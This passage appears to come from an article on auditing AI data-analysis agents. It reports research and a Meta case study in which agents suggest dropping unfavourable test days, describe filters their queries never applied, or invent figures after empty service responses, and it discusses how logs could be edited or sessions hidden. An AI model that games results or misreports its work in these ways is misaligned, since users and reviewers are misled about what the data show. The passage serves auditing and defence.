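Overall, 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, whereas random choice from the agents' analyses would give about 5%. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. The excess could also have a more innocent explanation, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that did not appear in the agents' set. The comparison also depends on the agents, prompts and personas, but it cost only about $100, far less than recruiting dozens of research teams.

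### Removing the bad days

The problem has also appeared in everyday work at Meta, where an AI agent helps staff with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a number of sessions the agent suggested removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users also asked for this kind of help. The paper doesn't report how often either happened.

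If a new version has no effect, dropping the two worst days of a 14-day test raises the chance of finding a significant improvement from about 2.5% to roughly 12%. Suppose the days are independent and equally noisy. On average, the two worst will be 1.70 and 1.21 standard deviations below zero, so the other 12 will total 2.91 standard deviations above zero. This raises the average z-statistic from 0 to 2.91/√12, or 0.84.

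Fixed programs calculate the numbers in reports by Meta's agent, and the agent can issue a formal report only if every table and figure links to one of their outputs. But a fixed program will correctly average 12 days out of 14, so this check alone would not reveal that two days were left out. Meta therefore also audits completed sessions for exclusions added after the results came in, searches across metrics or time windows, and experiments that users extended after seeing interim results.

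A log of the data would not reveal every distortion. Balani and Panda gave a model the same summaries of results with different instructions. When told to look only for weaknesses, the model wrongly cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none under neutral instructions. Another language model judged the responses, so the exact rates are uncertain. The numbers in the summary did not change, so checking the input data would not have exposed the problem.

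### A join that lost a year

Agents also lose data by accident. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent, scored zero on a test. In 405 of them, the agent had delivered a normal-looking but wrong answer without reporting a problem.

In one example, an agent combined two tables with an inner join, and a whole year of data disappeared without an error message. In another, an agent tried to put two top-five rankings side by side but did not say how to match them, so the software paired every row in one ranking with every row in the other and produced 25 rows instead of five.

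Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a runtime that sits between the agent and the data. The agent works through eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query. It has to name the inputs to each operation, and RADAR records the operation and its result. When the agent loads a table, for example, RADAR stores the table's source, columns and row count.

RADAR then uses these records to check what the agent does next:

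- It rejects a query that refers to a column that does not exist.
- It rejects a join with no matching condition, unless the agent says that it wants every combination.
- It rejects a filter for a value that is not in the column. If the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", a filter for "United States" would return nothing.
- If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR shows the agent the relevant values and lets it decide whether the empty result is right.

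The third check applies only if RADAR has a complete list of the column's values. It compares the number of values on the list with the number of distinct values in the column. If the agent has seen only the first few rows, a value missing from them may still be in the column, so RADAR lets the query run.

In the case of the missing year, RADAR recorded the agent's own inspection of the joined table. The inspection showed the gap, so the agent could repair the join. But none of the checks that Yan and colleagues describe would reject a join just because it lost some rows. If the agent had not inspected the result, the year might have stayed lost. A row ledger that compared the years before and after the join would have shown the loss without that inspection.

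RADAR did better than the strongest rival on all three tests. In the main experiments, every system used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Test | Tasks | Strongest rival | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 104 | 53.2% | 72.3% |
| DA-Code | 500 | 46.4% | 52.9% |
| DABStep | 450 | 32.9% | 52.4% |

Human experts scored 76.8% on KramaBench. RADAR scored lower than DS-STAR on DABStep's easy tasks (80.6% against 86.1%), but only 72 of DABStep's 450 tasks were easy.

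Across all 1,054 tasks, DS-STAR made 405 silent errors and RADAR made 289. With its checks turned off, RADAR made 377, so the checks do seem to help. But 289 is still more than one task in four, and it excludes wrong answers that earned partial credit, because Yan and colleagues looked for silent errors only in runs that scored zero.

The improvement was also uneven. Errors in transforming data, such as faulty joins, fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, while errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This makes sense, because software can detect that "United States" is not in a column, but without a declared scope it can't easily detect that a question about last year's adult patients needs a file the agent never opened.

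### A stated filter that never ran

An agent's account of its own work is not a reliable log either. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, give a hypothetical example in which an agent reports excluding trial accounts from a sales comparison, but its query included them. The answer may still be correct if the same region ranks first either way. It could become wrong when the company adds accounts, even if the stated rule and the query stay the same.

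They tested how often correct answers came from faulty queries. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered 100 database questions under each of three types of prompt. It got 20, 22 and 24 right, and 11, 13 and 11 of those correct answers came from queries that failed the check.

These shares, roughly half, are uncertain because there were few correct answers. For the first type of prompt, the 95% confidence interval is 32% to 77%. The checker compares each query with a reference query, so it can also reject a valid query that does the same thing in a different way.

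One of the prompts, which required the model to summarise the steps in words before writing the query, is more relevant to the problem of the missing filter. Of its 100 queries, 83 ran, but only 67 of the answers were consistent with both the query and the summary. At least 16 of the queries that ran therefore had answers that were inconsistent with the query, the summary or both. Dutta and Moharir don't say how many of these involved a filter.

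Dutta and Moharir suggest that the agent first fill in a structured "execution contract" listing the tables, filters and joins it intends to use. Software can then check that each filter appears in the query. This tests whether the agent applied its exclusion rule but, as they acknowledge, does not show that the data were complete.

### Queries that come back empty

Agents often get data by querying a web service, and the service may leave out records without warning. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four similar queries to a commercial service for finding people by job and company size:

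| Job level | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | No filter | 160,884 |

The service reported success for every query. In the second, it did not recognise "vice_president" and returned zero records, as if no such people existed. In the third, the size filter used a hyphen where the service required a comma, so the service ignored the filter and returned companies of every size. An agent might notice a result of zero records, but the third query's count of 160,884 looks plausible.

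Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary tasks using services like this. Of 192 runs, 94 ended on an empty response. In 11 of those 94, the model had retried with a different value but still did not recover the data. The models mostly tried synonyms, which could not work because the accepted word was not one of them. One model dropped the filter and got 42,619,384 records.

In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user that there were no matching records. In another 12%, it made up a figure. Most of the rest hedged, which is better but still leaves the user without the data.

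The 94 runs do not measure how often this happens in everyday use, because Li and colleagues chose services likely to cause it. None of the 355 queries they sent to two other companies' services failed in this way. They declare a competing interest, as their organisation operates the platform that carried the queries.

A simple remedy is to publish the full list of accepted filter values where software can read it. For one filter, the description gave only one example of an accepted value, and the models got it wrong in all 88 attempts. When Li and colleagues provided the full list in this way, there were no failures in 89 attempts. If the service does not publish a list, the agent can repeat the query without the filter. If the first query returned nothing and the second returns thousands of records, the filter value may be wrong. If both return the same number, the service may have ignored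 the filter.

### What an agent's package should contain

A package that holds only an agent's final data and code would hide most of these problems. To check the input, a reader needs four more things:

| Contents | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The source files, untouched and with hashes | Invented sequences that are not in the supplied file |
| A log of every read, with the exact query and the number of rows returned | 1,000 rows taken from a file of 10,000, or a query that returned nothing |
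| A row ledger for every step | A year that disappeared in a join |
| Every discarded subset, with its result | A 14-day result behind a reported 12-day one |

The source files should come from whoever supplied the data, because the agent's log can't show rows that the user removed before uploading a file. A web service may not supply a file, so the package should store the response as it arrived, with the date and the number of records the query would match without its filter.

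The read log should also record which reads were used to calculate the reported result, since an agent may open the full file but use only a sample. The .science package is a good starting point, although its list of inputs was empty in the glioblastoma example.

The package can record each discarded subset without copying it, by storing a 1 for every row the agent used and a 0 for every row it left out. For a file of 10,000 rows, each subset takes up 1,250 bytes, so 100 subsets take up 125 kilobytes. The package should also keep the agent's instructions, because in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents that differed only in persona reached opposite conclusions.

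### Long logs and incomplete logs

Most of the useful checks compare numbers, so a short program can do them even when there are too many analyses for a person to read. In the persona experiment, for example, 160 agents each tried 100 analyses, 16,000 in total. The program can list every read that returned fewer rows than the source holds, every step that lost rows without a stated reason, and every subset that gave a different result from the reported one. A person then has to read only those entries, perhaps with a language model's help. This is safer than asking the model to judge the whole project, given how many sound projects Gemini flagged.

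The more serious objection is that the log itself may be incomplete. The software that controls access to the data should write the log, not the agent, but even that log can have gaps. RADAR lets agents run Python code and records the code's declared inputs and output, but if the code filters rows partway through, there may be no row count for that step. Daley and colleagues describe a similar gap at Meta, where an agent that never loads a set of instructions doesn't follow them, and nothing signals that they are missing.

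People can also edit logs. When Luo and colleagues planted data leakage in existing projects, they changed the logs to match. A dishonest researcher could edit logs to remove evidence of leakage. Hashing each entry together with the one before it, and sending the latest hash to an outside time-stamping service during the session, would make later edits detectable.

Neither step helps if whole sessions are missing. According to Miao and colleagues, one run costs about $1.68 and takes about 15 minutes. For about $34, a researcher could run 20 sessions, keep the one with the best result and submit its complete, unedited log. The company that hosts the agent could report how many sessions had opened a file with the same hash, but a researcher could get around this by changing one character in the file or by running an open model on their own computer. If the analysis were registered beforehand,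 the researcher would at least have to lie about how many sessions they ran to hide the others.

Dutta and Moharir warn that logs can also reveal confidential information. A log of hospital queries might include a patient's rare diagnosis, so some logs will have to go to a data editor privately, as the data do.

Even with these gaps, journals should ask for the logs. Luo and colleagues found the undisclosed subsets and invented data because they had the systems' code and logs, which the systems had not tried to disguise. Logs are much less reliable when someone is trying to hide something.
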